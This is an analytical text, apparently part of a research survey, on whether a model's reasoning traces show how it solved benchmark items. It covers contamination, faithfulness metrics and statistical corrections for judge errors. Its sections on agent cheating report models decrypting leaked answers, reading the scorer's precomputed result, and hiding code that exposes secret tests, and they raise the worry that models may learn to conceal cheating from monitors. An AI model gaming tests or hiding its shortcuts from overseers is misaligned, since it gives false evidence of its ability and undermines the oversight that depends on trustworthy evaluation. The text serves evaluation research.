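The panel reads only the written solution, so its count misses any shortcut hidden behind a sound derivation. For example, the tank derivation would pass even if the model had copied B from a header. The expert labels don't correct for this, because the experts also saw only the text. Detecting such a shortcut requires an experiment on the model, such as the truncation test of Wang and colleagues.

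The panel could also flag a solution for asserting a formula that the model did derive. This would happen if the model worked out the formula in reasoning that is not part of its solution, then stated it in the solution as a known result. How often this happens is unknown, but it is a real possibility for models that write a long trace and then a short reply.

The audit checks whether solutions demonstrate the ability under test. It does not apply to recall questions, where remembering the answer is the ability being tested. When Ren and colleagues tried an untuned version on general-knowledge questions, it flagged 75.5% of the answers.

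### A correct answer after a wrong calculation

A trace can give stronger evidence of memorization when its reasoning leads to a different answer from the one the model gives. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes such a case from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

The problem asks for the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025. The answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator of that probability in lowest terms. The model correctly counted 27,904 such subsets out of 32,768. It then subtracted one for the empty set, which its count had already excluded, and got 27,903. The last line adds 27,903 and 32,768, which makes 60,671, but the model gave 237, the correct answer.

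The final number cannot have come from the written sum, and Anthropic takes it as a sign of memorization. The company then searched the training data, which its filters were supposed to have cleared of test material, and found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by other models. This check doesn't depend on the trace, but Anthropic doesn't say in the card whether the search found this particular problem. The model might also have calculated the answer without writing down the steps, since without the mistaken subtraction, 27,904/32,768 reduces to 109/128, and 109 + 128 is 237.

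The discovery did not lead to a corrected score. In the next system card, for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported 99.79% on the 2025 examination and warned that contamination might have inflated the result. A single trace can reveal that test material is in the training data, but it doesn't show how much that material raised the score.

### Problems seen in training on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's work on SWE-bench Verified began with a similar clue. The benchmark has 500 problems drawn from bugs in public Python projects. A model is given a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and its change must pass tests it cannot see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, such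 as tests that require a function name the description never mentions.

A model that passes such a test may know something that is not in the problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them concerns Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests require `edit_only`, a parameter added in Django 4.1 that the problem description does not explicitly request. In its trace, GPT-5.2 wrote that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

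The trace shows that the model used knowledge from outside the task, but a programmer who follows Django might know about `edit_only` from the public release notes without having seen the benchmark. To test for contamination more directly, OpenAI had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official fix and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much the replies revealed, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and people reviewed the strongest cases.

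All three models reproduced details of some problems or their fixes, but the published examples vary in strength:

- **Gemini 3 Flash**, given only a problem's identifier, reproduced the fix with its exact line numbers. This is the clearest case.
- **GPT-5.2** received a phrase from the description and produced the two added lines of code. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but the model put the lines too early in the function, where they would reject some valid logins.
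- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a comment and four lines of code that the fix removed. Those lines were in the project's public code before the fix, so they could have come from there.

The questioning shows what the models can recall when prompted to, but not that they relied on it during a benchmark run. None of the published examples involves the `edit_only` problem. The trace links outside knowledge to one particular run but doesn't identify its source. Together they make a reasonable case for contamination. They don't provide a corrected score, because OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model could recall, and it stopped reporting the benchmark instead.

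### Familiarity with the ARC-AGI format

A model's knowledge of a benchmark's format is harder to interpret than knowledge of its answers. In ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the benchmark, keeps the official test puzzles private so that models cannot memorize them.

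ARC Prize (2025) found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the colours that ARC assigns to integers in its reasoning, although the prompt represents each grid as rows of integers and mentions neither ARC nor colours. The model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and paired magenta with 6, as ARC does. ARC Prize concludes that the model's training data must have contained enough ARC material for it to recognize the format from the integers alone.

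A model is unlikely to guess two of ARC's colours by chance, so this is strong evidence that it recognizes the format, but only of that. ARC Prize believes that this familiarity helps models solve the puzzles but is unsure how much, and it could not tell whether developers caused it deliberately. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), treats the familiarity as a new form of contamination, in which performance depends on how well the training data cover a field.

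ARC Prize reports no independent check of the Gemini finding. Developers could provide one by disclosing what they trained on. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6, which it had trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but not specifically for ARC-AGI-2. An evaluator could also reassign the integers that represent colors, so that 3 no longer stands for green, and see whether the score falls. The puzzles' logic would stay the same, so a lower score would suggest that the model had relied on the familiar notation.

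ARC Prize has since used traces to explain low scores as well. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its analysts went through the recorded reasoning and moves from every public run of the two models on its interactive games, looking for the causes of failure. A reader can compare the reasoning with the moves in a game, but a one-line answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't allow that comparison.

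### Cheating by agents

Agents leave more evidence than models that only answer questions, because a log can record each file they open and each command they run. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested while it worked on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark. It identified the benchmark, then found and decrypted the answers. The suspicion appeared in its reasoning, and its searches and downloads confirm what it did.

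Anthropic later revised the score in the system card's changelog. It had flagged 11 answers in the multi-agent version of the test. When it reran those problems without giving the model access to the leaks, the model still got 8 right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. A visible shortcut therefore did not mean that the model couldn't solve the problem without it. DAA would have marked all 11 answers wrong, which would have lowered the score by nearly four times as much.

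METR has found many cases of cheating in programming and research tasks, and it found most of them without relying on hidden reasoning. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The program searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring code had already worked out, and returned it. The code itself proves that o3 took this shortcut, and o3's comments in the code describe it.

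To find such runs, METR looked for implausibly high scores, had a language model search the outputs for cheating, and then reviewed the suspicious runs by hand. On one set of runs by an older Claude model, both the score check and the language model caught two cases of cheating. The language model alone caught two more, and the score check alone caught one. METR warns that its counts may therefore be much too low.

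OpenAI then helped METR check whether o3's hidden traces matched its output. METR built a classifier that read the instructions, the trace and the output, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past requests to o3. OpenAI sent back the 15 that scored highest and 10 others chosen at random. The flagged traces contained reasoning about cheating that closely resembled what o3 had written in its output. This is good evidence that o3 did not conceal these cheats. It is weaker evidence of how often traces omit cheating, because the classifier would probably give its highest scores to cases where the cheating was explicit.

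METR (2025) later published 10,919 agent transcripts so that others could test such monitors. The best monitor had a 0.96 chance of ranking a run with reward hacking as more suspicious than one without. But nobody had reviewed 8,229 of the runs labelled harmless, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. If a better monitor found reward hacking that the original search missed, it would count as a false alarm.

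### How cheating changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

How evaluators treat cheating can matter more than the measurement itself. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task did not allow as cheating. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

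In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
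| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheats as failures assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, as DAA does for shortcut solutions. Excluding the cheats avoids this assumption but removes all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks.

OpenAI gave METR access to the model's full reasoning, but METR does not say that the traces exposed the cheating. Both of its examples involve actions that would appear in the submissions and commands, so the traces may have added little. The case is clearer evidence for auditing logs than for auditing traces.

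The full traces may still matter for what METR looks for next. METR sees it as a good sign that the model misbehaves openly, and attributes this partly to OpenAI not training against the chain of thought. It would be more worried if future models showed far less cheating, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR could not settle whether they had with an ordinary test before release, which would not give it the deep access it needs to the developer's internal systems.

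## How much a partly unfaithful trace shows about how an item was solved

If a new model's traces show less cheating, the model may be cheating less or reporting it less. The same ambiguity arises when a model answers a single benchmark item correctly and its trace shows no sign of a shortcut. How confident an evaluator should be that the model didn't take one depends on how often its traces reveal the shortcuts it takes, and on how likely a shortcut was before she read the trace.

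### What a clean trace is worth

Bayes' rule combines these two quantities. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. Let $S$ mean that the model used a shortcut, and let $E$ be what the evaluator sees in the trace:

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(\text{not } S \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid \text{not } S)}$$

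The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often the evidence appears with a shortcut and without one. Evidence that appears equally often in both cases has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds of a shortcut unchanged.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items like the tank problem, and every prompt has the answer key in its header. The model works out 800 answers and copies the other 200, so the probability that any one answer was copied is 20% and the odds are 0.25. Chen and colleagues found a mention rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that rate, 75% of the traces for copied answers leave out the key. Assume for now that the traces of honest solutions never mention it. A trace that doesn't mention the key then has a likelihood ratio of 0.75, which lowers the odds to 0.1875 and the probability to about 16%. With a mention rate of 90%, the ratio is 0.1 and the probability falls to about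 2%.

Counting gives the same result. At a mention rate of 25%, 50 of the 200 shortcut traces mention the key. The other 150 are among the 950 clean traces, so about 16% of clean traces (150/950) come from shortcuts. The table shows this percentage for other starting points.

| Chance of a shortcut before reading | Mention rate 2% | 25% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4% | 2% | 0.5% |
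| 20% | 20% | 16% | 7% | 2% |
| 50% | 49% | 43% | 23% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% | 73% | 47% |

The bottom row could describe a very hard benchmark, on which the model solves a tenth of the items and copies the rest. Even if its traces mention the key for nine out of ten copied answers, an answer with a clean trace still has a nearly even chance of being copied. A clean trace therefore gives the least assurance on the hard items whose scores attract the most interest.

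The mention rate used to judge a trace has to come from the same kind of shortcut as the one suspected. In the logic puzzles of Cornish and Rogers, R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the chance of a shortcut starts at 20%, a trace that doesn't mention one would lower it to about 1% at the first rate and leave it at about 20% at the second. A leaked answer key is a helpful hint, so the second rate is the closer match.

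A sound derivation is also evidence that the model worked out the answer, if the model is less likely to write one for an answer it copied. Suppose it writes a sound derivation for 95% of the answers it works out and for half of those it copies. A clean trace with a sound derivation would then have a ratio of 0.75 × 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.39, and would lower a 20% probability of copying to about 9%. That figure is probably too low, because multiplying the factors assumes that whether the model writes a sound derivation for a copied answer is unrelated to whether it mentions the key. A model is probably less likely to mention the key when it can write a smooth derivation of the copied answer.

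On some items this kind of evidence is very strong. When o3 read traces from METR's hard mathematics problems, it missed 0.7% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. A cleared trace was therefore about 0.007 times as likely to come from a run that used a clue as from one that didn't, which is enough to lower the estimated probability of clue use from 20% to 0.2%. On a multiple-choice question, this ratio will be much closer to 1.

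Checking that the answer follows from the trace adds little evidence of how the model reached it. In the tank problem, B follows from 240 ÷ 10 = 24 whether the model calculated the answer or copied it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) has models produce an intermediate structure from which a fixed rule can compute the decision. It treats agreement between the structure and the model's decision as self-consistency only, because a model could reach the same decision by a shortcut. Its stricter measure also requires the decision to follow the structure after an experimenter changes the structure.

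Reading more traces of the same item helps much only if mentions of the key are spread across items. If each trace has an independent 25% chance of mentioning the key, all eight traces omit it about 10% of the time, so eight traces without a mention are as strong evidence as one from a model with a 90% mention rate. If the mentions instead cluster on a few items, as the flat faithful@k curves for metadata hints suggest, eight traces without a mention are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

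### What an admission is worth

A trace in which the model attributes its answer to the answer key is much stronger evidence of how it solved the item than a trace that doesn't mention the key. Suppose the model credits the key in 25% of traces where it used the key and 1% of traces where it didn't. The likelihood ratio is then 25, so seeing such a trace raises a 20% probability that the model used the key to about 86%. Even a model that rarely admits to shortcuts can provide strong evidence when it does, provided that it almost never admits to one falsely.

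That condition fails when the evaluator counts mentions of a key that didn't influence the answer. A model might work out 24 hours and then write that its answer matches the tag in the header. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* warns that a trace may bring up a cue only in a final check, which is why its judge looked for more than words from the hint. Suppose 20% of honest traces mention the key only in such a check. The ratio for a mention falls to 1.25, so a mention raises the chance that the model used the key from 20% to only 24%. A clean trace also becomes less informative, because fewer honest solutions produce one, and it lowers the chance only to 19%.

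Mehta's experiment came close to this situation. When he told models to look for hints, they reported hints 86.4% of the time when the prompt contained one and 68.2% of the time when it didn't. Taken at face value, these rates give a ratio of only about 1.3.

Hase and Potts's training produced far more useful traces. On logic questions, they reported that 87% of influenced answers were caught and fewer than 3% of the others were wrongly flagged, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of at least 29. If the prior probability that an answer was influenced is 20%, a flag raises it to 88% or more, and a pass lowers it to about 3%. These figures apply to cues like the ones in the training data.

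Even when a model admits to using a shortcut, its trace also doesn't show whether it could have solved the problem without one. Claude Opus 4.6 still solved 8 of its 11 flagged BrowseComp problems when Anthropic removed the leaks.

### Which shortcuts planted hints can stand in for

An evaluator usually knows how often a model mentions planted cues, but suspects a shortcut that nobody planted. The rates for planted cues apply best when the real cue is also in the prompt, has a similar form and points to the right answer. For example, an answer key left in a header is almost the same as a metadata hint. If the key reaches an agent through a file or a search result, mentions are likely to be less frequent, since all 15 models that Gema and colleagues tested acknowledged cues less often when the cues came through a tool.

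Memorized answers are different because the prompt contains nothing for the trace to mention. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish memorization, which reproduces text almost exactly and typically survives only small changes in wording, from comprehension, their term for learned associations that survive a paraphrase. A model that answers by association may have no single source to name. To measure how often traces mention recall, an experimenter would have to know which answers came from memory, for example by training a model on half of the items.

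A benchmark item may also be flawed, for example because its checker accepts a wrong program or because one option stands out by its length. The planted hint closest to this case displays grading code, but it shows the model the flaw directly. A model that learned to exploit a flaw during training may report it even less often. Chen and colleagues rewarded models for following hints, and in most settings those models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. At that rate, a trace that mentions no flaw is almost no evidence that the model didn't exploit one.

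Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested whether artificially produced unfaithful traces resemble those that people find in ordinary answers. They produced some by giving a model the right answer and telling it to write a justification. For others, they took mathematics problems that the model had got wrong, added a user's remark favouring the right answer, and kept the traces that reached it without mentioning the remark.

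They then trained probes to separate each kind from genuine solutions, and applied the probes to traces that experts had labelled for *FaithCoT-Bench*. They scored the probes by how often they ranked an unfaithful trace above a faithful one, where guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on the instructed justifications did not transfer to the expert-labelled traces. Probes trained on the hint cases transferred in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to traces that ended in wrong answers, where they averaged 0.62 across layers. On traces that ended in right answers they averaged 0.56, which could be due to chance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, probes trained on the mathematics hints did not transfer, although those trained on logic-question hints did in an exploratory test.

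Planted hints are therefore a better substitute than instructed justifications, but this experiment offers little support for using them on correct answers, which are what raise a score. The evidence is also indirect, because the probes use activations from completed traces and the labels are based on how the traces looked to experts.

### One item and a whole benchmark

In the example with 950 clean traces, the evaluator can estimate that about 150 of them hide a copied answer, but she can't tell which ones. Evidence too weak to show how the model solved one item can still support an estimate for the whole benchmark, because she can correct for errors in both directions if she knows how common they are.

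She can estimate the number of shortcuts by dividing the number of admissions by the mention rate. With 50 admissions and a rate of 25%, the estimate is 200. If the true rate were 10%, the estimate would be 500, and if it were 40%, it would be 125. Most of the uncertainty comes from the mention rate, and reading more traces does not reduce that uncertainty.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit when she finds no admissions. If 0.6% of traces contained one, a sample of 500 would have none about 5% of the time, so the true share is probably below 0.6%. That means fewer than about 2.4% of the answers are shortcuts if the mention rate is 25%, but as many as 30% could be if it is 2%.

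A claim about one item needs evidence about that item, such as the wrong sum followed by the right answer in Anthropic's mathematics example. Even strong evidence of this kind can show almost nothing about other items. The 7% in the table is an average over items and could be far too low for a particular one, because a model with a mention rate of 70% may mention the key nearly every time on some items and never on others.

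### Correcting a shortcut rate for the judge's errors

Estimates for a whole benchmark usually depend on a judge model, which misses some shortcuts and flags some sound solutions. Let $s$ be the true share of shortcuts, $t$ the share of shortcuts that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of sound solutions that it wrongly flags. The share $q$ that it flags comes from both groups:

$$q = s\,t + (1 - s)\,f \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

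Suppose a judge flags 180 of 1,000 correct answers. On a sample with reliable labels, it caught 70% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound solutions. The corrected share of shortcuts is (0.18 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10), or about 13.3%. Of these roughly 133 shortcuts, the judge caught about 93 and missed 40. The corrected total is fairly close to the raw count of 180, but the other 87 flags were false alarms, so nearly half of the flagged answers were sound.

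The correction is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the 10% false-alarm rate was measured on 100 sound solutions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17%. That uncertainty alone means the share of shortcuts could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. An evaluator who wants to correct a low shortcut rate should therefore devote much of her labelling effort to sound solutions, because they produce most of the errors.

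The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the sample and on the benchmark. Young's two main labelling methods differed by as much as 30.6 percentage points, for Qwen3.5-27B. For OLMo-3.1-32B and Seed-1.6-Flash, the method that was usually stricter found more mentions. These results are a reason to check the assumption for each model, since a correction that worked for one could make another's estimate worse.

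If the judge looks only for admissions, the evaluator has to correct for silent shortcuts as well. With a mention rate $m$, and with $t$ and $f$ now describing how well the judge spots mentions, the share of shortcuts is:

$$s = \frac{q - f}{m\,(t - f)}$$

For example, a judge might flag 5% of traces, catching 90% of those that mention a shortcut and wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. If models mention a shortcut in 25% of the cases where they use one, about 18% of the answers came from shortcuts. If they mention it in 50% of those cases, the share is about 9%.

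A poor judge can still agree with human labels on most traces. The judge in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* agreed with the researchers on 80% of 100 traces. About 16 of those traces credited the hint, so a judge that labeled every trace as not crediting it would have agreed on about 84%. Evaluators therefore need $t$ and $f$ separately.

Researchers can test judge models without experts by damaging traces in known places. *C2-Faith* (2026) plants errors in some traces and deletes steps from others, then tests whether the judges notice. The judges' ranking depended on the task, so a judge that is good at finding a contradiction may be worse at noticing a missing step. These tests measure whether a judge reads the text well, but they can't show whether a model that wrote a flawless derivation used it to reach its answer.

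### How faithfulness tests perform against known answers

Researchers have checked the accuracy of the tests from the earlier sections on traces with independent labels. *FaithCoT-Bench* compared eleven detection methods, including a random guesser, with its expert labels on traces from four models and four question sets. The table shows the published F1 scores for eight of the methods, averaged over the question sets. Perfect detection would score 100.

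| Method | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model, whole trace | 72.2 | 52.3 |
| Judge model, step by step | 64.0 | 45.2 |
| Inserted mistakes | 52.1 | 37.6 |
| Early answering | 45.4 | 36.5 |
| Paraphrasing | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| Shuffled options | 38.0 | 29.6 |
| Removed steps | 37.1 | 35.2 |
| Random guessing | 39.8 | 24.6 |

Judge models did best, and several of the experimental tests barely beat guessing. On the two open models, paraphrasing, shuffling options and removing steps scored slightly below guessing. Inserting mistakes worked best on algebra problems, where one wrong number tends to affect everything after it.

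*FaithCoT-Bench* concludes that more capable models write more deceptively plausible traces, which makes detection harder. The lower scores in the second column are weaker evidence of this than they look, because F1 falls when there are fewer unfaithful traces to find. The random guesser's score fell by 15 points, and the best judge's fell by 20.

Because the experts saw only the text, these scores favour judge models, which read the same text and look for the same signs. An experiment that detected a hidden shortcut behind a neat derivation the experts had accepted would be scored as wrong.

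Angdembay and colleagues reanalysed the same labels and split the traces by whether the answer was right. In the released data, 107 of the 789 labelled traces with correct answers were unfaithful, or about 14%. The benchmark's paper gives 185 of 790, or 23%. The 14% is uncertain because of this mismatch and because the documentation mixed up the label codes for right and wrong answers until July 2026.

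Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, had a 0.83 chance of ranking an unfaithful trace above a faithful one when the answers were right, and a 0.68 chance when they were wrong. The first figure matters more for benchmark scores. If the judge's scores for faithful and unfaithful traces followed bell curves of equal width, it could catch 75% of the unfaithful traces while flagging 25% of the faithful ones. A flag would then raise the chance that a trace is unfaithful from 14% to about 32%, and a pass would lower it to about 5%. That is enough to choose which traces to investigate, but not to conclude that any one of them is unfaithful.

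The same analysis examined a common test that deletes one step at a time and treats a trace as more faithful if the probability of the answer changes more. Among correct answers, the traces that experts called faithful scored lower on average (0.23) than those they called post-hoc (0.41), the opposite of what the test assumes. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem fills in the missing step, while a justification for an answer the model couldn't derive stops working when a step is removed.

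They found the same reversal in their hint cases, where the labels came from an experiment instead of from experts. This is weaker independent confirmation than it seems, because their genuine traces came from problems the model could solve unaided, where its answers would naturally survive a deletion. Jia and colleagues found a similar result by blocking the answer's access to the trace and measuring how much the answer probabilities shifted. The shift was smaller for Qwen3-8B than for a model distilled from R1, although Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged hints in 89.4% of cases and the other model's in 54.3%. An answer that depends heavily on its trace may therefore come from a model that was struggling, and dependence by itself is a poor sign of honesty.

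Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to build cases in which the true reason is known by editing facts stored in a model. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edited one version of the model to treat her as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer No, but an explanation that calls her a lawyer is faithful only to the second version. They then measured how often each test scored the faithful explanation in a pair above the unfaithful one, where chance is 0.5. The table gives the range over four tasks and two models, from the paper's first preprint.

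| Test | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Filler text | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.51 | 0.61 |

No test was reliably better than chance in every case. Of the four in the table, filler text had the highest single score, 0.82 for Qwen2.5-7B on fact-checking, but it scored only 0.28 for Gemma-2-9B on the same task. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, and was statistically significantly better than chance in five of the eight cases.

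The edits did not always work. On an analogy task, the supposedly faithful explanation was the more natural one for the edited models less than half the time, so the low scores there may reflect failed edits. Tests that gave only a yes or no scored far lower than those that measured the change in probability. For filler text in Qwen's fact-checking case, the yes-or-no test scored 0.008 and the probability test scored 0.82. Ties probably explain much of that gap, because a yes-or-no test often gives both explanations the same verdict, which the scoring counts as a failure.

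Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, built the BonaFide benchmark from tasks whose outputs reveal which intermediate steps the model must have carried out. It contains 3,066 labelled traces from 13 tasks and 10 models. Most faithfulness tests performed close to chance and got worse on longer traces. The best had a 0.70 chance of ranking traces correctly, and its performance did not carry over between settings. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, a flag from a test that good would raise a 14% chance of unfaithfulness to about 22%, and a pass would lower it to about 8%. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* compared six methods on seven trace-analysis tasks and likewise found none that was best on all seven.

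A faithfulness test therefore can't deliver a verdict on an item by itself, and its result means different things depending on its design.

| Design | What one result supports | What the opposite result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | The trace omits a hint that changed the answer: clean traces are weak evidence against cues of this kind. | The trace credits the hint: the model can report such cues. The rest of the trace may still be inaccurate. |
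| Early answering | The answer is settled early: the model didn't need the later text. It may have recalled, copied or calculated the answer. | The answer appears late: something in the later text mattered, possibly a copied answer. |
| Inserted mistake | The answer follows the mistake: the model used the altered step. | The answer stays the same: the model ignored the step, corrected it or landed on the same option. |
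| Filler text | Filler works as well as the trace: the model can solve the item without written steps. | Filler fails and the trace works: the words probably helped. |
| Reversed question | The answers contradict each other: at least one derivation was wrong or did not decide the answer. | The answers agree: little, because recall also gives consistent answers. |
| Probe of internal states | The probe reads the answer early: the information was there, though the model may still change its mind. | The probe finds nothing: it may be too weak. |
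| Reading for shortcuts | The trace shows a shortcut: good evidence about this answer, but not that the model needed the shortcut. | The trace looks clean: as much reassurance as the mention rate allows. |

### Checks that do not depend on the trace

An evaluator can often learn more by changing the test than by studying the trace. The easiest change is to turn off the reasoning. This shows whether the model needs the written derivation, but not whether the answers it gives without one come from memory, a cue or unwritten calculation.

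She can test for memorization by changing the numbers. A 360-litre tank that fills in 9 hours and drains in 12 takes 36 hours to fill with the inlet and drain both open, and a model that works out net rates should find this version no harder than the original. Nwadike and colleagues point to Mirzadeh and colleagues, who replaced the fixed questions of GSM8K, the grade-school maths benchmark, with many controlled variants.

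Suppose a model scores 90% on the original items and 75% on the variants. If it remembers a share $r$ of the original answers and would solve the remaining items as often as it solves the variants, then:

$$0.90 = r + (1 - r) \times 0.75 \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{0.90 - 0.75}{1 - 0.75} = 0.60$$

The model would have memorized 60% of the items, yet only 15 points of its score, a sixth of its correct answers, would depend on that memory. It could have solved the other memorized items without it. The calculation assumes that the variants are as hard as the originals and that the model didn't memorize hard items more often than easy ones. Awkward numbers can make a variant harder. The evaluator can check for this by giving both sets to a model whose training ended before the benchmark was published. If that model also scores lower on the variants, they are harder.

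A model cannot recall verbatim an item written after the model's training ended. Results on such items support claims about the benchmark but not about a particular old item, since nobody can guarantee that the new questions match the old ones in difficulty. New items also stay unseen only for a while, as Anthropic found when rephrased mathematics exam questions turned up in Claude Opus 4.5's training data.

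If the suspected cue is in the prompt, the evaluator can delete it and ask again, but one failure without the cue is not enough to show that the model relied on it. Angdembay and colleagues collected problems that a model had got wrong without a hint and right with one. On one further attempt without the hint, the model solved 59% of them. Repeated runs give better evidence, because a model that solves an item half the time without the cue will fail five such runs in a row only about 3% of the time.

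She can also replace the right key with a wrong one. If she changes the header from B to C and the model's answer to the tank problem also changes to C, the header decided the answer in that run. If the answer stays B, the model may still have used the correct key in the original run, because Redwood's thirty models followed wrong hints much less often than right ones.

Repeated clean runs also let her score the item without deciding how the model solved it the first time. If the model gets the tank problem right in six of ten runs without the key, she can give it 0.6 points. Full credit would include whatever the key contributed, and zero credit would treat the model as unable to solve the item alone.
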